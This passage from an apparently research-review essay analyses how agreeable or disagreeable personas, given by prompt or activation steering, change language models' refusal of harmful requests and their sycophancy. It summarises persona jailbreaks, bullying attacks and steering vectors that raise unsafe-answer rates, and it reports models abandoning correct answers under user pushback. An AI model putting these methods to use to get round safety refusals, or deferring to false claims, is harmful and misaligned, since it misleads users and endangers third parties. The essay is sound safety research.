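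This partly supports the rule-rejecting explanation. A disagreeable model doesn't necessarily stop doing what the user wants, so it might answer a harmful request rudely but completely. In the same paper's negotiations, however, disagreeable buyers and sellers almost never reached a deal. Holding out can serve a negotiator's own aim, whereas the abusive programmers had nothing to gain by leaving the game unfinished. A disagreeable character may likewise need its own reason to refuse a harmful request, and it lacks the concern for the victim that would provide one.

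### Whether a contrary character refuses the user

A disagreeable character is also uncooperative, so it might refuse people simply because they asked. Fitz and colleagues' sycophancy test is relevant, though it concerns knowledge questions. The table gives the percentage of answers each model changed after the user disputed them.

| Model | No persona | High agreeableness | Medium agreeableness | Low agreeableness | Low conscientiousness |
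|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 9.5 | 16.0 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 98.8 |
| Llama-3-70B | 79.2 | 92.8 | 37.6 | 6.4 | 87.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 91.7 | 91.5 | 73.5 | 58.1 | 83.8 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 62.5 | 51.1 | 31.6 | 23.9 | 65.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 40.5 | 40.0 | 26.1 | 13.2 | 80.7 |

All five models gave way less often when they were disagreeable, and in Llama-3-70B the rate fell from 79.2% to 6.4%. But the same prompt also made models worst at recognising wrong actions. These two effects would influence compliance with a harmful request in opposite ways, and the benchmarks don't show which is stronger.

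Results from the medium prompt, which describes a character neither high nor low in agreeableness, suggest that the two effects can be separated. This prompt also made every model change fewer answers, but it lowered scores on the commonsense moral questions by at most 7 points, and Llama-3-70B's score rose by 3. Much of the firmness therefore came from removing the default agreeableness and did not require cruelty. The firmness is also easily lost. When Fitz and colleagues combined low agreeableness with low conscientiousness and high neuroticism, GPT-4.1 changed 81.9% of its answers, probably because the prompt also described the character as unsure of itself.

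Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Floor*, tested a persona that was contrary but not malicious. Their Skeptic is direct and challenging, questions assumptions and prefers correctness to politeness. On a ten-item questionnaire, it lowered the agreeableness score of Amazon's Nova Lite from 4 to 1 and that of Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 4 to 2.5, while conscientiousness did not change in either model. They compared the Skeptic with no persona and with five other personas, each high in one of the Big Five traits. In the sycophancy test, a user confidently asserted something false, and the model could correct the claim or agree with it.

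| Persona | Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed | Nova Lite agreed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 30% |
| High agreeableness | 15% | 35% |
| High conscientiousness | 15% | 40% |
| High openness | 15% | 45% |
| High neuroticism | 20% | 45% |
| High extraversion | 15% | 50% |
| Skeptic | 15% | 5% |

Zhang, Wang and colleagues use the term "alignment floor" for the minimum level of alignment that a model keeps whatever persona it has. They estimate it from the range of sycophancy rates across personas:

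range = highest sycophancy rate − lowest sycophancy rate

A range below 10 points counts as a high floor, meaning that developers can change the persona safely. Claude's range is 5 points and Nova's is 45. Nova's range would be 20 points without the Skeptic, a persona that improved its behaviour.

The critical persona strengthened alignment on the weaker model and made no difference on the stronger one. Each figure is based on only 20 questions, so Nova's improvement is a fall from six agreements to one. Zhang, Wang and colleagues report a p-value of 0.046 for it, which matches a one-sided test; a two-sided test would give about 0.09. The Skeptic prompt also tells the model not to accept claims at face value, so Nova may have been following that instruction more than acting out a personality. Fitz and colleagues' disagreeable prompt contains no such instruction and shifted five models in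 the same direction, which makes the result more believable.

Neither experiment shows that a contrary model refuses harmful requests. Zhang, Wang and colleagues left out harmful compliance, arguing that a model which can't resist a false claim is unlikely to resist a harmful request. Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models are a counterexample, because they agreed with more false claims but refused openly harmful requests about as often as before. A harmful request also gives a sceptic less to object to. A question about how to make a weapon may contain no false assumption, so a character who cares only about correctness could answer it in good conscience. The Skeptic would be more useful against a jailbreak that depends on an invented excuse, because it has reason to doubt the excuse.

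Uncooperativeness alone wouldn't make a model usefully safe. A spiteful character would probably refuse harmless requests too, so an experiment would have to count refusals of both harmful and harmless requests before crediting the persona with better judgement.

### Disagreeable personas under bullying

In *Bullying the Machine*, Xu, Sanghi and Kankanhalli (2025) had one language model use psychological pressure to try to force another to give unsafe answers. The victim model had a persona based on the Big Five personality traits. They report that it was more likely to give unsafe answers when either its agreeableness or its conscientiousness was weakened.

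This result is the most direct support for the rule-rejecting explanation among these studies, because the outcome is unsafe output rather than rude language or a wrong moral judgement. It is also evidence against a simple version of the pleasing explanation, which predicts that an agreeable victim would give in first to end the conflict.

The wording of the personas makes the result harder to interpret. *Bullying the Machine*, an article from the researchers' own department, NUS Computing, gives "is critical and not easily influenced" as an example of a low-agreeableness prompt. That sounds more like the Skeptic than like Fitz and colleagues' immoral and selfish character, and such a victim should have been harder to bully. Perhaps a critical character is more willing to argue with a bully and gets drawn into a hostile exchange that a polite assistant would have ended by refusing. Or perhaps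 any move away from the default assistant weakens safety training, which would also explain why low conscientiousness had a similar effect.

Most harmful requests also don't involve bullying. A disagreeable model might give in to an insulting attacker but refuse the same request from a polite stranger, so the study doesn't show how disagreeable personas respond to harmful questions asked without pressure.

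## Why refusal does not fit on the agreeableness scale

Both explanations assume that agreeableness has a consistent effect on refusal, but they disagree about whether it makes refusal more or less likely. A third view is that neither holds in general, because refusing a harmful request is disagreeable to the user and agreeable to the person it would harm. The weaker version of this view holds that agreeableness combines tendencies with opposite effects on refusal, so the result depends on how the experimenter words the persona. The stronger version holds that refusal is part of the assistant character that developers train, and that traits affect it only by moving the model away from that character.

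### One refusal and two recipients

The test requests that Li and colleagues print include one for ways to plagiarise someone's work without getting caught. With a system prompt describing a conscientious and agreeable character, Llama-3.1-8B replied, "I can't help with that. Is there something else I can assist you with?"

This reply is uncooperative towards the user because it withholds what they asked for. It also implies that the user intends to do something wrong, which a trusting character would be slow to assume. But the reply is considerate towards the person whose work is copied, since it protects someone who isn't there to object. A list of plagiarism strategies would be generous to the user and callous to that person. Whether refusing or complying is agreeable therefore depends on whose treatment we are rating.

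A simple formula shows why a single agreeableness score can't settle the matter:

change in refusal = a × (change in concern for the victim) − b × (change in eagerness to accommodate the user)

Here a and b are the positive weights on the two tendencies. If both are 1, a persona that raises concern by 3 and eagerness by 1 strengthens refusal by 2, while a persona that raises concern by 1 and eagerness by 3 weakens it by 2. A questionnaire that adds the two tendencies would give both personas the same agreeableness score.

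The people affected also differ from one request to another. The medical prompts in Li and colleagues' test set include dangerous self-treatment, where the likely victim is the user, and sympathy for the user might lead a model either to answer or to refuse. The financial prompts include tax evasion, which has no identifiable victim, so a refusal would have to come mainly from respect for the law rather than from sympathy. The same persona could therefore refuse more in one area than in the other.

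### The parts of agreeableness

*Assessing the nature of large language models* (2023) lists "likeability", "conformity" and "friendly compliance" as other names psychologists have used for agreeableness. Likeability is consistent with either answer to the plagiarism request, but conformity and friendly compliance both suggest giving the user the list.

The NEO-PI-R, a widely used Big Five questionnaire, divides agreeableness into six facets. The last column of the table gives each facet's most plausible effect on a model that receives the plagiarism request.

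| Facet | A high scorer | Likely effect on refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | assumes that others mean well | weaker |
| Straightforwardness | is frank and avoids manipulating people | stronger, since plagiarism is deceptive |
| Altruism | actively helps others | either, depending on who counts as needing help |
| Compliance | gives way in a conflict | weaker |
| Modesty | doesn't feel superior to others | little, or slightly weaker |
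| Tender-mindedness | feels sympathy for others | stronger |

The compliance facet describes how someone handles conflict, not whether they obey every request. High scorers give way and hold back their anger, while low scorers argue and retaliate. Still, a refusal is a small conflict with the user, so the pleasing explanation relies mainly on this facet. The rule-rejecting explanation relies more on low altruism and low tender-mindedness.

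In *Between Facets and Domains*, DeYoung, Quilty and Peterson (2007) analysed 75 facet scales completed by 481 people and concluded that each Big Five trait has two main aspects. For agreeableness, these are compassion and politeness. Compassion means caring about other people's feelings. Politeness includes respecting authority, not being pushy and not taking advantage of people. In the plagiarism example, politeness alone therefore gives a character a reason to avoid being difficult with the user and a reason to avoid exploiting the author.

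HEXACO moves part of this material out of agreeableness. It puts fairness and sincerity under honesty-humility, and sentimental attachment to others under emotionality. What remains is forgiveness, gentleness, flexibility and patience, which all concern getting along with whoever is present. A character could therefore be highly agreeable and still willing to cheat an absent author. Fitz and colleagues note that this six-trait model has predicted antisocial behaviour better than the five-trait model.

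Researchers could apply these divisions to models without much extra work. In *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs*, Zhang, Wang and Su (2026) already generate contrasting text pairs for each NEO-PI-R facet, changing only the behaviour and keeping the situation and sentence structure the same. They aim to find internal features that control whole traits, but separate vectors for compliance and tender-mindedness, made from such pairs, would show whether the two facets have opposite effects on refusal.

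### Rule-following and conscientiousness

The rule-rejecting explanation combines indifference to victims with contempt for rules, but the Big Five mostly puts rule-following under conscientiousness. Fitz and colleagues used the IPIP-NEO, a public-domain counterpart of the NEO-PI-R, and in that questionnaire agreeing with "I break rules" is a sign of low conscientiousness. But one of its agreeableness items is also about sticking to the rules. That item belongs to a facet called morality, which corresponds to straightforwardness in the NEO-PI-R and is mainly about cheating and using people. The facet therefore covers rules that protect someone, while conscientiousness covers duty and promises more generally.

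A rebellious character is different from a disagreeable one. Someone who defies an unjust order to protect a stranger is both rebellious and compassionate, while a petty official may be cold and harsh without ever breaking a rule.

Personas with low conscientiousness are not very rebellious either. Li and colleagues describe theirs as careless, disorganised, inefficient, negligent, impulsive and sloppy, and Fitz and colleagues use similar adjectives. These words describe someone who forgets a rule or can't be bothered with it, rather than someone who rejects it. When Li and colleagues gave this persona the plagiarism request, Llama-3.1-8B began "I'm not really sure why you'd want to do that" and then offered some vague tips. The reply reads as careless, with no sign of defiance or ill will towards the author.

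The single-trait prompts in these two papers thus leave out the character that the rule-rejecting explanation describes most directly, one who knows the rule, understands its purpose and breaks it on principle or for fun. If low-conscientiousness personas comply with many harmful requests, the reason may be carelessness rather than disagreeableness, since a model has to notice the harm and hold to a policy in order to refuse.

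### Obedience and antisocial behaviour in people

Studies of people support both explanations, depending on the kind of harm. *Personality Predicts Obedience in a Milgram Paradigm* (Bègue et al., 2015) studied 35 men and 31 women who had taken part in a fake television game show, where they were ordered to give another contestant electric shocks. Eight months later, interviewers posing as opinion pollsters gave them a short Big Five questionnaire. The more agreeable and more conscientious participants had been willing to give stronger shocks. Women with a history of political protest had tended to give weaker ones, which again suggests that rebellious people aren't necessarily cruel.

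With only 66 people, the 95% margin of error on a correlation is about 0.25 in either direction, so the link could be weak or fairly strong.

By contrast, *Personality, Antisocial Behavior, and Aggression* (Jones, Miller and Lynam, 2011), a meta-analysis of many earlier studies, found that people low in agreeableness or conscientiousness tended to show more antisocial behaviour and aggression. This is much broader evidence than a single obedience experiment, though it concerns a different kind of act.

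The two findings are compatible. In the game show, the host wanted the shocks and only the victim objected, so a participant had to be difficult with the host to be kind to the victim. An aggressive person usually acts on their own initiative, and hurting the victim pleases no one else. Agreeableness restrains that kind of harm because the victim is the only person to be agreeable to.

A harmful request to a chat model looks more like the game show, since the user wants the harm and the victim is elsewhere. If models behaved like people, this would favour the pleasing explanation. But the most agreeable GPT-4o in the simulated Milgram experiment stopped early, unlike the agreeable human participants. Perhaps the word "agreeable" in a prompt evokes sympathy more than deference, or perhaps GPT-4o recognised a famous experiment and gave the approved answer. In either case, the human results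 show that agreeableness can increase or reduce harmful compliance, but they don't show which to expect in a model.

### Overlap between trait vectors

The trait vectors that Li and colleagues extracted overlap, so steering with them may not separate the traits, although a vector can in principle change one trait without changing the others. The table gives the cosine similarity between the agreeableness vector and each of the other trait vectors, averaged over layers.

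| Model | Conscientiousness | Openness | Extraversion | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.03 | −0.07 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.37 | −0.11 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.33 | −0.29 |

In Llama, the agreeableness and conscientiousness vectors have a cosine of 0.44, so steering towards agreeableness with strength 1 also moves the activations by 0.44 along the conscientiousness vector. If refusal then changes, either trait could be the cause.

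Li and colleagues describe the traits as weakly correlated on average, with a mean cosine of 0.09 on Llama and 0.08 on Gemma. Those averages are low partly because neuroticism's negative cosines with most other traits cancel the positive ones. The ten cosines have a mean absolute value of 0.30 on Llama and 0.24 on Gemma.

An obvious remedy is to subtract the shared part. For two vectors of length 1, the adjusted agreeableness vector is:

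v(A)′ = v(A) − cos(v(A), v(C)) × v(C)

The resulting vector is orthogonal to the conscientiousness vector v(C). On Llama, it keeps about 90% of the agreeableness vector's original length.

Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026), in *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, tested whether such adjustments separate the traits in practice. They steered Llama-3-8B and Ministral-8B for each Big Five trait and had GPT-4o-mini rate the models' answers to interview questions from 1 to 5. In the strictest version, they adjusted all five vectors together so that every pair was at right angles. The table shows the rating after steering towards the high end of a trait minus the rating after steering towards the low end, so the largest possible difference is 4.

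| Model | Trait they steered | Difference in agreeableness | Difference in conscientiousness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Agreeableness | 3.67 | 2.78 |
| Llama-3-8B | Conscientiousness | 2.56 | 2.89 |
| Ministral-8B | Agreeableness | 2.78 | 0.56 |
| Ministral-8B | Conscientiousness | 2.00 | 2.44 |

On Llama, steering for agreeableness with the adjusted vectors still changed conscientiousness by 2.78 points, about as much as with the original vectors. On Ministral, steering for agreeableness hardly affected conscientiousness, but steering for conscientiousness made the model much more agreeable. The adjustment also made the writing less fluent, and Bhandari and colleagues suggest that it removes shared components the models need to write well.

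The overlap may come partly from how the answers were rated. A judge that reads a friendly, helpful answer may also rate its author as more organised, much as people tend to assume a likeable person has other good qualities. Neuroticism fell by 3.11 points when Llama was steered towards agreeableness with the adjusted vector, which would fit with the judge forming a good overall impression of the character. Bhandari and colleagues did not check the ratings against human judges.

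Frising and Balcells found less overlap with a different method. They used linear regression to find directions in Llama 3.3 70B that predict the Big Five scores of fictional characters, and the directions for the five traits were roughly at right angles to each other. An average difference between two sets of texts includes everything that distinguishes them, whereas regression fits the direction that best predicts a score. But the Llama-3-8B results show that directions at right angles don't necessarily have separate effects on behaviour.

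Experimenters could also steer several traits at once, for example by raising agreeableness while holding conscientiousness steady. But *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) reports that the more traits are active, the more weakly each must be steered to keep the text coherent. For now, a result from a vector labelled "agreeableness" is best read as the effect of a broader change in the model's social manner.

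### Refusal as part of the Assistant character

The stronger form of the third view explains refusal by the character as a whole rather than by individual traits. Developers train one particular character, the helpful and harmless assistant, and refusing may be part of what that character does, much as doctors keep confidences whatever their temperament.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for this character inside Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They prompted the models to play 275 roles, such as consultant, jester and ghost, and to answer the same 240 questions in each. They then averaged the activations for each role and used principal component analysis, a method that finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. In all three models, the main direction ran from fantastical or theatrical characters to professional ones such as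 reviewers and consultants. The default assistant lay almost at the professional end. To measure how close a model is to its default, they defined:

Assistant Axis = mean activation as the default assistant − mean activation across fully played roles

Researchers tested the axis on 1,100 jailbreaks that tell a model to play someone likely to help with harm. The jailbreaks produced harmful answers 65% to 89% of the time, depending on the model, while the harmful questions alone did so at most 4.5% of the time. Steering the models towards the assistant end of the axis greatly reduced the harmful answers. A gentler method, activation capping, intervenes only when a model's position on the axis falls below a typical value, and moves it back up to that value. This cut harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering scores on tests of ability.

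Most of the improvement under steering came from harmless answers, and refusals rose only slightly in some models. For example, when asked how to disrupt polluting businesses, a model playing an eco-extremist suggested boycotts and reports to regulators. This answer helps the user and spares the businesses, so it avoids the conflict between being agreeable to one and to the other. The assistant end of the axis therefore covers more than refusal, and an experiment that counts only refusals would miss part of its protective effect.

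The assistant character still overlaps with agreeableness, however. Lu and colleagues took the axis from two trained models and used it to steer their base versions, which had not yet had assistant training. The base models then described themselves more often as friendly, kind or helpful. The traits closest to the default assistant included patient, generous and supportive in Llama, but methodical and conscientious in Gemma. Developers seem to build the assistant from helpful human characters already in the training text, with a mix of agreeableness and conscientiousness that varies by model.

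*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) found a similar mixture when it tested steering for 53 traits. One of its models was already so respectful, dependable and peacekeeping that steering towards these traits did not increase them. Steering easily made the same model impolite, but also easily made it rigid about protocol, so insisting too much on rules can be as much of a departure from the default as rudeness.

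Two personas equally far from the assistant can differ in how often they give harmful answers. Lu and colleagues had Qwen 3 32B adopt a role in one exchange and asked it a harmful question in the next. "Angel" and "demon" were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. Across roles and models, the correlation between position on the axis and the rate of harmful answers was 0.39 to 0.52, so position accounts for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation. Lu and colleagues conclude that leaving the assistant character makes harmful traits possible but not inevitable. The new character's nature also matters, and agreeableness is one way to describe it.

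### What a coarse trait can still predict

A trait can predict behaviour even if it combines several causes. Li and colleagues ranked the same personas by attack success rate in four models, and under system prompting the rankings were similar, with correlations of 0.71 to 0.96 between pairs of models. In all four, the disagreeable persona gave more unsafe answers than the agreeable one. This consistency would be surprising if agreeableness had nothing to do with refusal. A developer can use these results to judge which of the prompts is riskier without a theory of facets.

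But every model received the same adjectives, so the consistency across models does not show that other descriptions of the trait would give the same result. Most of the words in the agreeable prompt are about caring for people, and the disagreeable prompt describes a lack of care. Only "cooperative" and perhaps "trusting" suggest giving in to the user. The comparison is therefore mostly about what DeYoung and colleagues call compassion. An equally agreeable persona described with politeness words, such as obliging, deferential and anxious to avoid conflict, might weaken refusal, and a developer could not predict this from the rankings.

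## Prompting and steering compared at both ends of agreeableness

When Li and colleagues gave the same personas to the same models by steering instead of prompting, the agreeable persona gave more unsafe answers than the disagreeable one on Llama-3.1-8B, reversing the order found with prompting. Their experiment measures harmful compliance at both ends of agreeableness, so it tests the two explanations more directly than studies of sycophancy or moral judgement do.

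### How the experiment works

Ten of the 25 personas set a single trait high or low, ten combine two or more traits, and four imitate the Dark Triad. The last is a neutral baseline with every trait at moderate. Li and colleagues gave the personas to four standard models (Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-27B, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-27B) by system prompt alone, by system prompt with five sample exchanges, and by steering.

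Each persona was tested on about 380 harmful requests, so one percentage point is about four requests. The system-prompted conditions were run three times, and their overall rates differed by less than two points between runs. Repeating them therefore adds little information, and most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of requests and from the judge. Three people also labelled 100 of Llama's answers as safe or unsafe, and their agreement with each other had a kappa of 0.71 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). This kappa does not measure how well Llama Guard 3 agreed with them.

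### Results with a system prompt

The table gives the attack success rate for each persona, in percent.

| Model | Neutral | Agreeable | Disagreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.3 | 2.7 | 11.3 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 10.7 | 7.0 | 20.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2.8 | 10.2 | 40.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 4.3 | 10.3 | 47.8 |

The disagreeable persona gave unsafe answers about three to five times as often as the agreeable one in every model. On Llama and Gemma, the agreeable persona was the safest of all 25. On Llama, it answered only two or three fewer requests unsafely than the neutral persona, so the agreeable prompt left refusal practically unchanged there. On Gemma, the difference was about 14 requests.

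On both Qwen models, by contrast, the agreeable persona gave more unsafe answers than the neutral one, but so did all 24 other personas. The increase was therefore not specific to agreeableness and does not support the pleasing explanation. Even the conscientious persona, whose description suggests no wish to please, raised the unsafe rate to 7.7% and 8.3%.

Much of the increase over the baseline may come from losing the assistant label. The neutral baseline prompt begins "You are a helpful AI assistant", while the printed persona prompts begin "You are a person who", so comparing a persona with the baseline changes both the label and the traits. The agreeable and disagreeable personas differ only in their traits, so comparing them with each other is fairer.

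Personas that combine agreeableness with other traits show how much depends on the rest of the character.

| Prompted traits | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low agreeableness | 11.3 | 20.8 | 40.5 | 47.8 |
| Low conscientiousness | 41.4 | 42.0 | 35.2 | 47.0 |
| Low agreeableness, low conscientiousness | 19.7 | 42.0 | 40.8 | 46.5 |
| Low agreeableness, high conscientiousness, high extraversion | 4.0 | 21.7 | 10.0 | 11.7 |
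| High agreeableness, high conscientiousness | 3.7 | 12.3 | 7.5 | 6.8 |
| High agreeableness, high conscientiousness, low neuroticism | 14.7 | 47.8 | 37.2 | 43.5 |

Careless characters gave many more unsafe answers than disagreeable ones on Llama and Gemma, and about as many on Qwen. The effects of the two traits did not add up when combined. On Llama, a character with both traits gave fewer than half as many unsafe answers as one who was only careless.

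Li and colleagues call the disagreeable persona with high conscientiousness and high extraversion the Competitive Achiever. On the Qwen models, it gave only about a quarter as many unsafe answers as the persona with low agreeableness alone. A cold but diligent character may therefore still refuse, which suggests that coldness alone isn't enough to cause harmful compliance. But the combined prompts printed in the paper use three adjectives per trait instead of six, so the persona may also have been less cold. On Gemma, the extra traits made no difference.

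The last row of the table doesn't fit either explanation. Making an agreeable and conscientious persona calm too raised its ASR from 7.5% to 37.2% on Qwen3.5-9B and from 12.3% to 47.8% on Gemma, although calmness alone was fairly safe on both models. Another persona, open, outgoing and calm but with no antagonistic trait, reached 36% to 52% on Gemma and the Qwen models. Li and colleagues call this persona the Calm Manipulator, and if that name appeared in the prompt, the name would explain the result better than the traits do. They call the calm, agreeable and conscientious persona the Calm Authority, so its name might matter too.

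With sample exchanges added to the prompt, the agreeable and disagreeable personas each gave less than 1.5% unsafe answers on Llama and Gemma. On the Qwen models, the disagreeable persona still gave 27.0% and 34.3% unsafe answers, compared with 11.0% and 10.5% for the agreeable one. The examples are harmless conversations, so they may encourage safe behaviour by themselves. Li and colleagues tested this on Llama with neutral examples and no persona, and the ASR was 2.8%, slightly below the 3.3% baseline.

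However, that control may not have been entirely free of personas. Runs assigned to the careless persona gave unsafe answers 9.1% of the time, compared with 0.6% for those assigned to the agreeable one. If the prompts had been identical, the rates should have been too. Li and colleagues suggest that even neutral examples carry some personality, but some of the original persona text may also have remained in the prompts.

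### Results with steering

Steering produced a large difference on only one of the four models. The neutral persona has no trait vector to add, and Li and colleagues report a baseline from the steering runs only for Llama. For the other models, they reuse the baseline from the neutral system prompt in the table.

| Model | Baseline | Steered towards agreeableness | Steered towards disagreeableness |
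|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.8 | 72.3 | 45.3 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 10.7 | 11.5 | 10.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2.8 | 8.0 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 4.3 | 3.3 | 3.8 |

On Llama, the agreeable direction was clearly worse, but the disagreeable direction also raised the ASR twelvefold. On the other three models, the two directions differed by at most 3 points.

Li and colleagues conclude that Gemma's and the larger Qwen's safety mechanisms resist this kind of steering. All 24 steered personas on Gemma scored between 9.5% and 11.7%, very close to the baseline. But the steering may have been too weak to change the model's character. Li and colleagues used vectors of length 1 at strength 1 in every model, but checked only on Llama that this strength produced the intended persona.

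The right strength can vary a lot between models. Li and Kasneci (2026) studied three unrelated behaviours in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?* and trained their method with half the steering strength on Qwen2.5-14B that they used on two smaller models, because the 14B model's activations were larger. The vector's quality also matters. Bhattarai and Alhanai built artificial activations with a known true feature direction and found that the computed vector came much closer to it when the two sets of examples were well separated (a correlation of 0.91). Gemma's flat results therefore don't show that an agreeable or disagreeable Gemma refuses normally, since the model may never have become either.

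### Checks on the Llama result

Steering may have changed Llama's character more than prompting did. To address this, Li and colleagues compared the ASR at steering strength 1.0, the setting that best matched the prompts' effect on everyday replies.

| Persona on Llama-3.1-8B | System prompt | Steering, strength 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| High agreeableness, high conscientiousness | 3.8 | 81.8 |
| Low conscientiousness | 41.4 | 29.5 |
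| Dark Triad composite | 31.3 | 66.3 |
| Neutral | 3.3 | 3.8 |

Li and colleagues call the first row the prosocial persona paradox because its character was among the safest under prompting but the most dangerous under steering. Harmful compliance rose in all eight subject areas, including from 4% to 100% on violence and from 2% to 54% on manipulation.

The steering strength of 1.0 is a compromise between three personas. For the agreeable and conscientious persona, steering matched prompting more closely at 0.75, where they differed by 0.33 on the judge's scale from −2 to 2, than at 1.0, where they differed by 0.41. This persona may have been somewhat over-steered, but such a small mismatch could hardly explain an increase from 4% to 82% by itself.

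As another check, Li and colleagues steered five personas at strengths from 0.25 to 2, and the average ASR rose from 11.3% to 70.2%. At the weakest strength, the average was below the same personas' 21% under prompting, but their order was still almost the reverse of the prompted order (rank correlation −0.90). Li and colleagues report a p-value of 0.037 for this correlation, but with only five personas, counting all 120 possible orders gives about 0.08. The agreeable and conscientious persona's ASR was at least as high as the careless persona's at every strength.

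Neither check used a persona that varied agreeableness alone. We therefore don't know how the 72.3% for the agreeable persona would change with weaker steering, or how much of the paradox comes from conscientiousness.

The same limitation applies to the replication on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Li and colleagues steered ten personas on this model, including high and low agreeableness on their own, but they report no separate figures for those two. At a steering strength of 4, the agreeable and conscientious persona gave 60.0% unsafe answers, compared with 25.6% for the Dark Triad composite and 9.4% for the careless persona. At strength 1, in a smaller test on four subject areas, the agreeable and conscientious persona gave 51.2% and the careless persona 33.8%. Under prompting, the careless persona gave more unsafe answers (21.5%)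 than the agreeable and conscientious one (6.3%).

QwQ-32B, another reasoning model, did not show the paradox. Its steered personas averaged 9.3% and differed little. On Qwen3.5-9B, the agreeable and conscientious persona did overtake the careless one under steering (23.5% to 7.5%), but the rates were lower.

### The angle between agreeableness and refusal

Li and colleagues explain the Llama result geometrically. They measured the cosine between each trait vector and the refusal direction at 17 layers. A negative cosine means that adding the vector should weaken refusal. The table compares the average cosine with the ASR at each end of the trait.

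| Trait | Mean cosine with refusal | Steered high (%) | Steered low (%) | High minus low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | −0.164 | 77.2 | 29.5 | +47.7 |
| Agreeableness | −0.105 | 72.3 | 45.3 | +27.0 |
| Openness | −0.090 | 81.0 | 40.7 | +40.3 |
| Extraversion | −0.025 | 48.0 | 62.5 | −14.5 |
| Neuroticism | +0.079 | 8.7 | 62.5 | −53.8 |

The cosines predict the order of the differences correctly, except that agreeableness and openness are swapped. Five of the 120 possible orders would match at least this well, so chance alone would produce such a match about 4% of the time. The cosine for extraversion predicts the wrong sign, but it is close to zero.

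For agreeableness, the cosine is strongest in the early layers. It reaches −0.229 at layer 12, slightly stronger than the −0.221 for conscientiousness, and fades to −0.002 by layer 24. Li and colleagues steered layers 8 to 15, where the cosines average −0.161 for agreeableness and −0.170 for conscientiousness. Based on these cosines, the two traits should have nearly equal effects, but the measured difference is much larger for conscientiousness.

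A rough calculation suggests that the push away from refusal is large enough to matter. At strength 1, each layer's shift along the refusal direction equals its cosine, and the eight shifts for agreeableness add up to about −1.3. Before scaling, the length of the refusal direction is the distance between the average harmful and the average harmless request, which was 2.5 at layer 8 and 7.7 at layer 24. If the shifts simply accumulate, steering towards agreeableness covers between a sixth and a half of that distance.

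However, the explanation fails when we look at each end of the trait separately. Steering Llama towards disagreeableness raised the ASR from its 3.8% baseline to 45.3%. If the explanation were right, it would have pushed Llama towards refusal and lowered the ASR.

We can split the effect of steering into a part that depends on its direction and a part that doesn't:

shared increase = (72.3 + 45.3) / 2 − 3.8 = 55.0 points

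effect of direction = (72.3 − 45.3) / 2 = 13.5 points

By this calculation, steering Llama in either direction along agreeableness adds 55 points, and the choice of direction raises or lowers the result by another 13.5. The geometric account explains only the effect of direction.

Combined personas make the problem clearer because some are exact opposites, so the geometry predicts opposite effects. In the table, the predicted push is the sum of the mean cosines, with the sign changed for each low trait. A positive number means a push towards refusal.

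| Steered traits on Llama-3.1-8B | Predicted push | ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| High agreeableness, high conscientiousness | −0.269 | 81.8 |
| Low agreeableness, low conscientiousness | +0.269 | 73.0 |
| High agreeableness, high conscientiousness, low neuroticism | −0.348 | 69.3 |
| Low agreeableness, low conscientiousness, high neuroticism | +0.348 | 70.8 |
| Low conscientiousness, high neuroticism | +0.243 | 73.8 |

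The persona predicted to push the model most strongly towards refusal gave slightly more unsafe answers than its exact opposite. Adding low agreeableness to low conscientiousness raised the attack success rate from 29.5% to 73.0%, although both vectors should have strengthened refusal.

Size may explain these results better than direction. Li and colleagues add the trait vectors together without rescaling the sum, so combined personas disturb the model more. Given the cosine of 0.44 between the agreeableness and conscientiousness vectors, their sum has length:

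√(1 + 1 + 2 × 0.44) ≈ 1.70

A larger steering vector could weaken refusal whatever its direction. But size can't be the whole explanation, because the ten single-trait vectors all have length 1 and their ASR ranged from 8.7% for high neuroticism to 81.0% for high openness.

Qwen3.5-9B provides another test, because its trait vectors have the same signs relative to refusal as Llama's. The high-minus-low differences had the predicted sign for only two of the five traits, openness and agreeableness, although no difference exceeded 4 points. Exact opposites again behaved alike: steering towards high agreeableness and high conscientiousness together gave 23.5% unsafe answers, and steering towards low values of both gave 25.0%. None of the four vectors gave more than 8.0% by itself.

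Some of these unsafe answers may be nonsense. Llama Guard 3 often marked broken text as unsafe in Li and colleagues' strongly steered Dark Triad runs, and Zhong and Li had a similar problem with their compliant persona. Li and colleagues describe the agreeable and conscientious persona's unsafe answers at strength 1 as coherent. They don't report how many of the disagreeable persona's answers were coherent, so 45.3% may overstate how much that persona actually helped.

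### Whether any steering weakens refusal

If steering damages refusal in general, Llama's results are weak evidence about agreeableness. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) found good reasons to suspect that it does. They made steering vectors entirely from harmless data and tested three older models on 400 harmful requests. A vector meant to reduce unnecessary refusals raised Llama-3-8B's ASR from 2% to 38.5%. Even a vector that made models format their answers as JSON, a standard way of structuring data, raised Llama-2-7B's ASR from 0% to 11.5%, though formatting has nothing to do with pleasing users or despising victims.

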